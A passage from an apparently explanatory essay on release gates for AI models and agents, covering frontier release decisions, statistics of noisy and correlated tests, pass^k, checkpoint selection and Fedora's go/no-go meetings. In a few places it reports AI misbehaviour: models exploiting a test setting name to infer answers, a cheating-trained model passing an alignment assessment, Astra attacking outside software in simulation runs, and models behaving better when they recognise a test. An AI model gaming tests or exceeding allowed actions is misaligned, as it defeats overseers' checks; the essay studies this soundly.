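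Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. It gave access only to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision didn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's risk assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it had found the catastrophic risks low, so the policy alone would have allowed a general release.

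In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The condition covers future models whose results no one has seen yet. How firm it is will depend on whether Anthropic sets in advance how much the filters must improve.

### Should an immature test have a veto?

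Many of these decisions would be easier to trust if each developer published a short list of tests that block release, mainly because of who decides. On the day OpenAI admitted that Astra might be Critical, Altman said publicly that the company was working to make it generally available, and OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. That doesn't make the September decision wrong, but someone who has promised a release while competitors release models every few weeks faces the same temptation as the shop's staff the day before a launch. The same remedy applies, and publishing the list would let outsiders check whether the company kept to it.

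The argument against letting a failed test stop a release is that many of the tests aren't good enough, and the Astra card has several examples. In a protein design test, the name of a setting on the test machine included the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model used it to work out how many correct answers to expect. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI based the preliminary thresholds for its new tests of Critical biology partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Good results can also mislead. When Anthropic trained a version of Opus that cheated on its tasks, the model still passed the company's automated alignment assessment, with a slightly better overall score.

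If every such test could stop a release, many of the stops would be mistakes, and developers would have a reason to avoid hard tests. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation in which Astra, given a difficult security exercise, attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. This is useful to know, but a company that expected every outside tester to have a veto might not have invited the institute to run tests.

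This is a good argument for keeping the blocking list short, but not for ignoring a bad result from a test that a company would have cited if the result had been good. An alignment test that is too unreliable to block a release can't excuse a decline in monitorability either.

People used their judgement to hold back Mythos Preview, which the written policy would have allowed, and to release GPT-4o, which had worried their own testers. A release gate can let responsible staff stop a release for reasons that aren't on the list, but require a signed, public waiver to release a model that has failed a listed test. A missing or immature test then does less harm, because somebody can still object.

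Some tests are already mature enough for the list of critical tests. A jailbreak that a developer has fixed should stay fixed, and OpenAI's regression tests on Astra found no material regressions. A monitorability test could be added soon. OpenAI says it has a limit in mind, and if it published that limit and how it measures monitorability before it finished training the next model, a failing result would be much harder to explain away.

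## How many tests must pass when the results are noisy?

So far, each of the shop's critical scenarios has run once and either passed or failed. But the agent can answer the same customer differently each time. Suppose it refuses the $350 refund in 95 conversations out of 100 and pays it in the other five. A single run will probably pass, and the shop will release an agent that keeps breaking its refund limit. A developer who lets a jailbreak test block a model's release has the same problem, and an unlucky run could also stop a good model.

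The team can keep the rule that every critical test must pass on the candidate build, but it needs a better definition of a pass. The definition should include how many times to run each test, how many failures to allow, and how much confidence the result provides.

### Why a pass is an estimate

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary by chance between identical runs. They ran three models on 500 real programming tasks, with two different sets of supporting software and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a two-point improvement based on one run of each version may be noise.

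Setting the temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness, didn't help. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so the model occasionally picks a different word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and an agent that starts differently may try a different solution.

Safety test results vary too. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Google model failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, either by not refusing or by giving an openly harmful answer. Sampling each prompt only once would understate that risk.

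The shop wants to know the agent's reliability, the share of conversations it would handle correctly if the test ran forever. A handful of runs gives only an estimate of that share.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A test's miss rate is the probability that a bad build passes it, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a good build fails it. Both depend on what the shop counts as good and bad. Suppose a good build overpays in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and a bad build in 1 of every 20.

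| Trials, with no failures allowed | Miss rate (bad build passes) | False-alarm rate (good build fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 2% |
| 60 | 5% | 6% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 26% |

One trial is nearly useless here, and 60 trials is a reasonable compromise. As the last row shows, under zero tolerance any agent with a nonzero failure rate will eventually fail if the test runs long enough, so a team that wants a pass has a reason to run fewer trials. The gate should therefore fix the number of trials in advance.

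### How strict should a gate with many tests be?

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If a good build has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, a pass-all gate accepts it only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A gate could instead require 17 passes out of 20.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, works out when such leniency is safe. In the model, every candidate is either good or bad, and the gate releases it if it passes at least *r* of *k* tests. Let *s* be the share of good candidates that the gate releases and *q* the share of bad ones. If there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, the reliability of a release, meaning the chance that a released candidate is good, is:

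reliability = *s* / (*s* + 100*q*)

Pollanen sets the miss rate of each test at 30% and the false-alarm rate at 5%. With eight independent tests and a pass-all gate, *s* = 0.95^8 = 0.663 and *q* = 0.3^8 = 0.0000656, so the reliability is just over 99%. With seven tests it would be about 97%.

With 20 independent tests, the pass-all gate is much stricter than it needs to be. The 17-of-20 rule keeps 98% of the good candidates and gives almost the same reliability. That looks like a strong argument against pass-all gates, but it depends on the word "independent". If a flaw slips past one test, it tends to slip past similar ones. Pollanen represents this by giving each candidate a score on each test:

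score = √*ρ* × (the candidate's own factor) + √(1 − *ρ*) × (fresh noise for each test)

Both terms in brackets are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the candidate passes the test if its score exceeds a threshold. A bad candidate's own factor represents how hard its flaw is to detect across the whole set of tests. The latent correlation *ρ* sets how much that factor matters, and when *ρ* is 0, the tests are independent. If *ρ* reached 1, all 20 tests would give the same result, so 30% of the bad candidates would pass everything and about 97% of the released candidates would be bad.

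| Passes required out of 20 | Good candidates kept (*ρ* = 0) | Reliability (*ρ* = 0) | Good candidates kept (*ρ* = 0.3) | Reliability (*ρ* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 17.8% |
| 17 | 98.4% | over 99.9% | 92.3% | 35.6% |
| 19 | 73.6% | over 99.9% | 76.8% | 68.3% |
| 20 (pass-all) | 35.8% | over 99.9% | 55.5% | 85.6% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 17-of-20 rule releases nearly two bad candidates for each good one. Even pass-all misses the 99% target.

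A team could add more tests, but this gets expensive. The table gives the number of tests a pass-all gate needs for 99% reliability:

| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Pollanen proves that, in this model, lengthening a pass-all suite can achieve any reliability short of 100%, but the share of good candidates that pass falls toward zero. Among the gates that meet the reliability target, Pollanen recommends the most lenient because it accepts the most good candidates.

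### How far to trust these numbers

All of these figures are model calculations for assumed error rates, and Pollanen did not measure any real release process. The figures depend heavily on the assumption of 100 bad candidates per good one. That ratio might suit a training run that saves hundreds of checkpoints, but most teams put a build through the gate only when they already think it is good. If half of the candidates were good, four independent tests would be enough for 99% reliability.

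The correlation is also hard to estimate. Pollanen imagines a team with 500 checkpoints, ten of them good, and 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, a pass-all gate gives 93.7% reliability and lets through 0.4 bad checkpoints on average. If the correlation is 0.4, reliability falls to 61.6% and the gate lets through an average of 4.3 bad checkpoints. The team can't get the correlation from a table of benchmark scores alone, because it has to estimate it separately for good and bad candidates, which requires knowing which are which.

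A team could skip the model and test the gate directly on candidates whose quality it already knows. Pollanen calculates that if the gate keeps at least 30% of good candidates and the imbalance is still 100 to 1, certifying 99% reliability this way would take about 221,000 known bad candidates, and the gate could not release any of them. Few teams will ever have that many. The model is more useful as a warning that 20 similar tests may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

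### Which failures may a gate forgive?

Pollanen says the lenient rule suits only tests that are all noisy indicators of one property. It is "not a licence to waive requirements that are each mandatory in their own right", which belong in separate pass-all checks.

All four of the shop's scenarios are mandatory. Under a three-out-of-four rule, the shop could release an agent that doesn't tell a customer with a burning heater to call the emergency services.

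Suppose instead that the shop wants to know whether its agent is polite, and has 20 AI judges with different instructions each rate the same set of conversations. The judges sometimes misread a joke or a regional expression. Here a 17-of-20 rule makes sense, because a few bad ratings are probably the judges' mistakes.

The distinction also applies within one scenario. If the agent pays a customer $350 in trial 12, that payment is a real failure and not a measurement error, however many other trials pass. The shop may still decide that one overpayment in 1,000 is tolerable, but then it should write that rate into the pass condition before the test.

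### Repeating one scenario

For tasks with a reliable checker, such as programming, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, because customer service needs an agent that succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%.

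To estimate pass^k from *n* trials with *c* successes, Yao and colleagues use the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain no failure:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. This is right on average but very jumpy for small samples. With ten trials and *k* = 8, ten successes give an estimate of 100%, nine give 20% and eight give 2%, although an agent with 90% reliability often produces any of these. A team that cares about pass^8 should run many more than eight trials.

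Yao and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline, checking whether the database ended up in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 2% on all eight (0.61^8). The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o completed some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

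More recent models show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. A trial passed only if the records ended up right, with no extra changes.

| Model | Success on one trial | Success on all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
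| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89% of the tasks, so a test that required only one success would have made it look excellent. Rerunning a test until it passes has the same effect. Checking only whether a conversation ended normally would also mislead, since Li and colleagues found many failed trials that ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

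The estimate assumes that earlier trials don't affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the shop's first trial refunds an order and nobody resets the database, the agent in the second trial may refuse because the customer already has the money, and the trial would then pass without testing the $200 limit. Li and colleagues reset the records and start an isolated session for every attempt.

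### What zero failures can show

Suppose the shop runs the identity scenario 300 times and the agent never reveals an address. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing a clean result is the upper end of what the data can plausibly support. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

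*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the "rule of three", after 300 trials without a leak, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks addresses in fewer than about 1% of such conversations. After 3,000 such trials, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

Doctors use the same rule for drug side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. It also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters just as much when testing an AI agent, since a checker that searches only for a full postal address would miss an agent that reveals the street and house number in separate messages.

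*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. A perfect score on 520 harmful prompts bounds the failure rate at about 0.57%, which is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time, and a model that misbehaves half as often would get one 77% of the time, so the result hardly helps to tell them apart. To bound the rate at one in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 clean trials.

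For rare and severe failures, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. To show that the agent reveals an address in fewer than one conversation in a million, the shop needs about three million trials without a failure. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, even giving that help once in a million attempts could be too often.

Kaur argues that clean safety tests are strong evidence when failures are fairly common. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 clean prompts carry more evidence than one observed failure. For rare failures, Kaur suggests using tests that provoke them. Suppose a skilled attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, that provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean ordinary prompts when the failure rate is one in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows them for a real campaign.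 But a failed attack does seem to provide as much evidence as many clean prompts, so a gate's most severe tests should probably include determined attackers as well as thousands of routine prompts.

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one wording of the refund request 3,000 times gives the shop much less information about refund requests in general than about that wording. The bounds also fail if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than it would with customers.

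### Gates that can answer "inconclusive"

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, turns these ideas into a testing tool for AI agents. The team sets a threshold, such as 85% reliability, and runs the scenario *n* times. The software then calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of reliabilities that fit the results reasonably well:

- If the whole interval is at or above the threshold, the test passes.
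- If the whole interval is below it, the test fails.
- If the interval contains the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

With 45 successes in 50 trials, the observed rate is 90%, but the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The test is inconclusive because the lower end of the interval is below the required 85%. It would still be inconclusive with 90 successes in 100 trials, but it would pass with 180 in 200, where the lower end is just above 85%. A rule that considered only the observed rate would have passed the build after 50 trials.

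For a list of tests, the software reports a fail if any test fails, an inconclusive result if none fails but at least one is inconclusive, and a pass only if all of them pass. The gate therefore requires every scenario to pass but judges each one statistically, which seems to be the right combination. With many scenarios, one may look like a regression by chance, so Bhardwaj applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence before declaring a regression in any one of them.

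A pass leads to release if the tests also covered enough of the agent's tools and behaviour, a fail blocks release, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. Bhardwaj justifies the manual review on the grounds that teams may reasonably accept some uncertainty. That is fine for tests of the agent's tone of voice, but an inconclusive critical test still needs more trials or a waiver.

#### Stopping early

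Two hundred trials per scenario is expensive when a complex agent run can cost $5 to $15. Bhardwaj therefore uses Abraham Wald's sequential test, which checks after every trial whether there is already enough evidence to decide. For example, the shop could set the test to distinguish an agent with 90% reliability from one with 80%, with at most a 5% chance of blocking the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one.

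The software keeps a running total. A success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.118, because success is slightly more likely for the better agent. A failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.693, because failure is twice as likely for the worse agent. The test passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail. Each failure raises the number of successes needed to pass by about six. Bhardwaj estimates that testing an agent with 90% reliability takes 52 trials on average, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test.

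Wald's limits allow for checking the results after every trial. Recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every trial and stopping as soon as it looks good is a milder form of rerunning a test until it passes, and the 95% no longer holds.

#### Comparing two builds

Detecting a regression takes even more trials, because the results of both builds are noisy. Under Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each build, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the drop. The software reports a regression only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

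A team can do better by giving both builds the same cases. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends paired tests for this. McNemar's test ignores the cases where both builds pass or both fail. It uses *a*, the number that only the new build passes, and *b*, the number that only the old one passes:

χ² = (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the new build fixes 12 cases and breaks 4. χ² = 7²/16 ≈ 3.1, which is below 3.84, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level, so the shop can't yet say the new build is better. For graded scores, such as a rating from 1 to 5, Song uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of the differences as well as their direction.

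If one of the four broken cases is a critical test, the build still fails. Song's method includes this rule. For ordinary quality, a scenario might need 95% of its cases to succeed in every one of three to five trials. For safety, authority and abstention rules, 100% must succeed, and a case the grader can't decide counts as a failure.

Song illustrates this with invented numbers. A prompt change raises an agent's overall score from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now approves three product reviews that contain personal data. The safety rule blocks the release despite the higher average.

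A build can pass every test and still fail some of the time. In Song's example, 20 cases test the rule on personal data, with five trials each. Even if all 100 trials pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. So a gate's results should show the number of trials next to the word "pass".

### Choosing among many checkpoints

The calculations above assume that the team tests one build that it chose beforehand. Developers often instead save many checkpoints, test them all and ship the best one.

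Suppose a flawed build has a 10% chance of passing the gate by luck. If the team tests 20 flawed builds, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Pollanen notes that the reliability figures in that model don't cover a build chosen from those that passed.

The same effect inflates scores. The checkpoint with the highest score probably got there through both ability and luck, and the luck won't repeat. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured it in 75 training runs of small models. They used half of the test questions to choose the most accurate checkpoint in each run, then compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. On the questions used to choose it, the chosen checkpoint was better by 1.33 percentage points. On the other half, it was better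 by only 0.05 points, which could easily be zero, so almost the entire gain was luck.

Noise can also inflate the top score on a public leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score overstates the winner's ability on 14 benchmarks, with results from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

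Noise is a bigger problem with small repeated updates, because a team normally keeps a change only if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. Suppose every proposed change really lowers the score by one point, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of the changes will look like improvements. They will appear to raise the score by half a point on average, but each one the team accepts will make the product a point worse.

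The remedy is to separate choosing from confirming:

1. Use one set of scenarios during development and to choose the checkpoint.
2. Freeze the choice by recording the digest of the complete build.
3. Run a held-out set of scenarios on that build, with the number of trials and the pass condition fixed beforehand.
4. Release the build only if it passes, and use the held-out results when telling anyone how good it is.

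Rerunning the old scenarios is enough to remove luck that came from the agent's randomness. But if the team has tuned the prompt to the wording of those scenarios, the build will pass them again and still fail with real customers. The held-out set therefore needs new wordings and situations that test the same requirements. Song recommends restricting access to it. If somebody inspects one of its cases to fix a fault, the case moves to the ordinary regression tests and a new one replaces it.

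Held-out tests can also become less reliable with repeated use, because each flawed build the team sends to the final run is another chance for one to pass by luck. The gate should count these attempts and get stricter as they add up, which takes fewer extra trials than one might expect. A build that overpays in 5% of trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 60 trials without overpaying, and about a 0.5% chance of getting through 104. If the shop runs 104 trials each time, it can send ten such builds to the final run and still have only about a 5% chance of releasing any of them.

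## How do teams run such a gate, and what does it cost?

Once a team has chosen its critical tests and the number of trials, it has to get a build through them while programmers are still changing the product. The procedure is short, but starting again after each failure is hard, and people under pressure look for ways to avoid it.

### The procedure

1. Fix the list of critical tests, the number of trials and the pass conditions before the first candidate exists.
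2. Build the candidate once and store the files. Every later stage uses those files.
3. Write a manifest of everything in the build and compute its digest. For an AI product, this includes any documents that the model searches for answers, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a company can update them without touching the model.
4. Run every critical test on that build, and record each verdict with the build's digest and the version of the test.
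5. Compare the verdicts with the list. A test that crashed or never started blocks the release, just as a failure does.
6. If anything in the manifest changes, give the result a new build identity and rerun every test whose inputs changed.
7. If a responsible person decides to release despite a failed or missing test, record a waiver with an owner and an expiry date.
8. Just before release, compute the digest of the files about to ship and compare it with the one in the test records. Ship those files without rebuilding them.

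The shop's previous candidate, build C, failed because two accounts at one address shared a reference number. In build D, the team gives every account its own number. This changes the tool definitions, which all four scenarios use, so no earlier pass carries over. The team runs each scenario 60 times on build D and allows no failures.

The first three scenarios pass. In the data deletion scenario, the test database stops responding after 40 conversations. The verdict is "error" and the gate stays shut, although nobody has seen the agent do anything wrong. The team restores the database, resets the accounts and runs 60 new conversations, which all pass. The team keeps the first 40 conversations in the record.

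Meanwhile, the marketing manager asks for a friendlier greeting. That would change the system prompt, so the team would have to run another 240 conversations. The team saves the greeting for the next release, checks the digest and ships build D.

### The same procedure for coding agents

In a guide to running AI coding agents, Jarmak recommends nearly the same steps. When an agent revises its code, the revision becomes a new candidate that needs a clean test environment and a new verdict. The team reruns the whole required sequence, including the tests the previous candidate passed.

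Jarmak separates three jobs. The agent proposes a change, a second program runs the tests, and a third decides whether the change moves forward. An agent therefore can't approve its own work by writing "passed" in a status field. If the test environment breaks, the change waits, but the failure doesn't count against the agent. The team still tracks how many runs it loses this way, because losing many leaves a different sample from the one it planned.

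The team returns a failed candidate to the agent with evidence, such as the command that ran and the check that failed. Without new evidence, another attempt has the same chance of passing as the last one. Jarmak also recommends rerunning the previous release alongside the candidate. If the old release now fails tests it used to pass, the environment has probably changed, and the new release should wait until someone finds out how.

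Jarmak acknowledges that research supports repeated trials with automatic checks, but that nobody has measured whether replaying a team's own tasks before each release makes its product more reliable. Jarmak's own tool, CodeProbe, has a looser gate that requires passes in the two most recent full acceptance runs. Those runs come from successive rounds of work, so they may be on different builds.

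### Fedora's go/no-go meeting

Before each release of Fedora Linux, a free operating system, representatives of development, quality assurance (QA) and release engineering hold a go/no-go meeting in a public online chat. Under the Fedora Project's rules, QA approves a candidate only if testers have performed all the validation tests and no accepted blocker bug remains unaddressed, with "no room for discretion in this determination." If the candidate falls short, the release slips by a week.

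The rule arose because Fedora had no procedure for choosing who would cast QA's vote, as the Fedora Project message *QA 'vote' at the go/no-go meetings* explains. If the vote followed entirely from the list of open blockers, it wouldn't matter who cast it, and anyone with another objection would have to file it as a blocker bug. In August 2011, Williamson added in *Small amendment to go/no-go determination process* that incomplete testing also prevents approval, and called this "a pretty obvious change".

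A bug becomes a blocker when the three groups agree that it violates Fedora's written release criteria. A few faults, such as an image that never boots, block a release automatically. Fedora allows two main exceptions, for bugs proposed five days or fewer before the meeting and for bugs that developers can't fix in a reasonable time. In both cases, the groups must first agree that the bug violates the criteria. After weighing how severe it is, how many users will encounter it and how long the release has already slipped, they can move it to a later milestone, which in effect waives it until then.

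On April 16, 2026, the Fedora 44 candidate RC-1.2 had four accepted blockers, according to the minutes of the Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026). One was an intermittent installer crash, which attendees accepted as a blocker because they believed it had 31 open reports. Nobody proposed waiving all four blockers, and attendees decided not to release the candidate.

A week later, the meeting could choose between RC-1.5, RC-1.6 and RC-1.7. The minutes of the Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026) record two late security blockers. One was a flaw that let a local user run code with full administrator rights. The other was a set of 271 unspecified security issues fixed in a new version of the Firefox browser. Attendees didn't know whether any of the 271 was serious enough to block the release, and decided it was more sensible to assume at least one was. Only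 RC-1.7, which was a day old, contained the fixes for both blockers.

Two other blockers were still open. The installer accepted boot partitions that were too small, and people at the meeting waived that bug until the Fedora 45 beta. The other bug needed a fix from outside developers who couldn't promise one in time, so it was waived until the final Fedora 45 release.

The participants treated missing tests less strictly. Nobody had run the advanced storage tests, because Red Hat had lost an employee, and nobody had tested Fedora alongside Windows 11 on one computer. The participants considered this coverage acceptable and approved RC-1.7, though a rule that leaves no discretion should have stopped them. They wrote the gaps down, but unlike the two bugs, the missing tests got no deadline.

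The chat log of the Fedora Project's *F43 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2025) shows how results from an earlier build can end up in the record for a new one. The candidate build RC-1.6 was about eight hours old, and its page seemed to lack desktop tests for computers with ARM processors. Testers had run them on RC-1.4, but that build had an earlier version of the desktop software. A tester had in fact entered results for RC-1.6, but in the column for a different type of processor. Most were copied from RC-1.4, and a few came from new checks. A colleague moved them to the right column during the meeting, and the project released RC-1.6.

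The Fedora Project's *Release validation test plan* treats each candidate as a separate test event, but a wiki page that people fill in by hand can't enforce that separation. Recording the build's digest directly from the machine under test could have caught both the copied results and the wrong column.

### What a reset costs

In the earlier example with ten scenarios, each build had about a 35% chance of passing everything. If every candidate has that chance, independently of the others, the team needs an average of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, candidates. The team succeeds within two candidates 58% of the time, but it needs more than five 12% of the time (0.65^5).

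Suppose a full test run takes two days and a round of fixes takes one. On average, the team needs 2.9 runs and 1.9 rounds of fixes, which takes nearly eight days, compared with two days if the first candidate passes. At $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, the shop's 240 trials would cost $1,200 to $3,600 per candidate, and about $3,400 to $10,300 per release.

These figures are too pessimistic if the fixes work. For example, if the first candidate has a 35% chance of passing, the second 60% and later ones 80%, the average number of candidates needed falls to about two. But if fixes break other things as often as they did in some of the studies described earlier, the figures are too optimistic.

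Fedora's numbering gives a rough comparison. Fedora 41 shipped as candidate RC-1.4 (Fedora Project, 2024), Fedora 42 as RC-1.1, Fedora 43 as RC-1.6, Fedora 44 as RC-1.7 and Fedora 45 as RC-1.4 (Phoronix, *Fedora Linux 45 Shipping Next Week On 3 November*). If the numbers count candidates, that is an average of 4.4 per release, but testers didn't run the full set of tests on every one. Fedora 45 also missed two release dates. The team had no candidate ready for the first (Phoronix, *Fedora 45 Will Not Be Released Next Week*), and open blockers stopped RC-1.2 a week later (Linuxiac, *Fedora Linux 45 Delayed Again, New Release Date Set for November 3*).

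The time a new candidate takes also affects which faults people are willing to call blockers. In the log of the Fedora Project's *Fedora Linux Final Go/No-Go Meeting* (2025), participants discuss a bug that crashed roughly 1% to 2% of one kind of installation of Fedora 42. A fix existed, but including it meant a new candidate and a delay. They decided the bug was too rare to block the release and that users could restart and try again. A second bug made some installations on virtual machines hang. The two bugs together affected about 5% of automated test installations of the main desktop version on virtual machines. A tester apologized for not reporting the second bug sooner. The tester had rerun the test each time because something else was more urgent.

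The gate also puts a burden on volunteers. In a 2014 Fedora Project mailing-list thread, Stephen Gallagher complained about "hero testing", the last-minute effort to check a late candidate before the meeting. He said it mostly failed to prevent a delay, was unfair to the testers and would put off newcomers.

### Freezes, small fixes and faster suites

Teams usually avoid resets by changing less. During a change freeze, they accept only fixes for serious problems. Fedora, for example, freezes its package collection before each release and then accepts only fixes for blockers and for bugs with a "freeze exception". Suppose each change has a 12% chance of breaking a critical test, which is probably too high because 12% was Firefox's rate for bugs of any kind. A candidate with eight changes would pass 36% of the time, and a candidate with one change would pass 88%.

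A freeze holds back other work, which then arrives all at once. At the Fedora 43 meeting, a participant worried that about 250 packages of a major desktop update would reach users as soon as the release was approved, making the testing of that desktop invalid. The update was already in the candidate, but the concern was reasonable because a first-day update can invalidate much of a gate's testing. A freeze also can't stop outside developments, such as the Firefox fixes.

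Teams often put small fixes on a release branch, a copy of the code kept apart from ongoing work. The two copies can diverge. Fedora warns its packagers that if a fix goes into a candidate but not into the main package collection, the next candidate may accidentally leave it out. Small fixes can also be crude. RC-1.6 of Fedora 43 contained what the QA lead called a "duct-tape fix" for keyboard layouts, used because the proper solution wasn't ready. It worked for the popular layouts but was known not to work for some rarer ones. For a neural network, there may be no small fix, so teams often change the prompt or the filter instead.

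A faster test suite shortens each reset. Running the shop's 60 conversations in parallel is much faster than running them one after another and gives the same evidence, provided that each has its own copy of the database. Replacing slow parts with stand-ins is riskier, as Boeing found with its thruster emulator, and running fewer trials lets more bad builds through.

It is usually better to finish the run and fix all the failures together than to stop at the first one. If ten scenarios each pass independently 90% of the time, about four in ten failing candidates will fail more than one scenario. A team that stops at the first failure has to fix it and build again before discovering the second.

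### How long do frontier models get?

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

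Automation shortens tests that a script can run, but it helps less with exploratory tests done by people, and some automated tests are getting longer. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser took 41 hours, longer than Anthropic's whole review of Mythos Preview before internal use.

It is hard to tell whether testing time has kept shrinking since 2025, because developers seldom publish when each round of tests began and ended. The known cases vary. Outsiders had nearly four weeks to attack o3-mini before its launch, and Astra's cybersecurity rating led to about four weeks of extra work. But Anthropic released three versions of Mythos within five months, which leaves only weeks to test each version unless testing one overlaps with training the next. Developers could make the trend visible by including the dates of each test in their system cards.

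### The case for releasing early and watching closely

Many large web services rely more on a staged rollout than on a gate before release. They send a new build to about 1% of users, compare its error rate with the old build's, and widen the release in steps. If the error rate rises, software switches users back to the old build, often within minutes.

Google popularized error budgets as a way to decide how much risk such releases may take. A team sets a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding in a month. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, which is 10,000 failures for a service with ten million requests. While some of the budget is left, the team may release as often as it likes. Once it has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. As with a critical list, people agree on the budget before they have a release to defend.

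The case for this approach is strong. Real users do things that no tester thought of, such as asking for $180 twice on the same order. They use the real system, so nobody has to wonder whether a test environment matches it. Small, frequent releases also make it easier to see which change caused a problem, and users don't have to live with a fault while its finished fix waits in a queue.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a build that fails in one conversation out of 20. The shop has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 60 conversations, or about 14 hours. On average, three of those 60 conversations will fail. If the shop had sent every conversation to the build at once, about 300 would have failed in the same 14 hours.

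### Where rollback doesn't help

The three customers matter a great deal if the fault was the one in the emergency scenario. Switching back restores the old software, but it can't unsend an address or bring back deleted data. So a useful question for each test is whether the shop could repair the harm after noticing it.

Under Fedora's criteria, a serious security bug blocks the release only if a later package update can't satisfactorily fix it, as when the bug affects installation. The installer is on images that people download and keep, so an update comes too late to fix it. After a meeting ends in a "go" decision, Fedora starts copying the release to its download servers around the world, and under the project's rules no later test result can reverse the decision.

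An AI developer that publishes a model's weights is in the same position, with more at stake. It can delete the files from its own website, but it can't delete other people's copies, see how they use them or force them to install a fix. With a little fine-tuning, anyone who holds a copy can also undo safeguards that passed every test. The gate therefore has to cover everything that matters about such a model before release.

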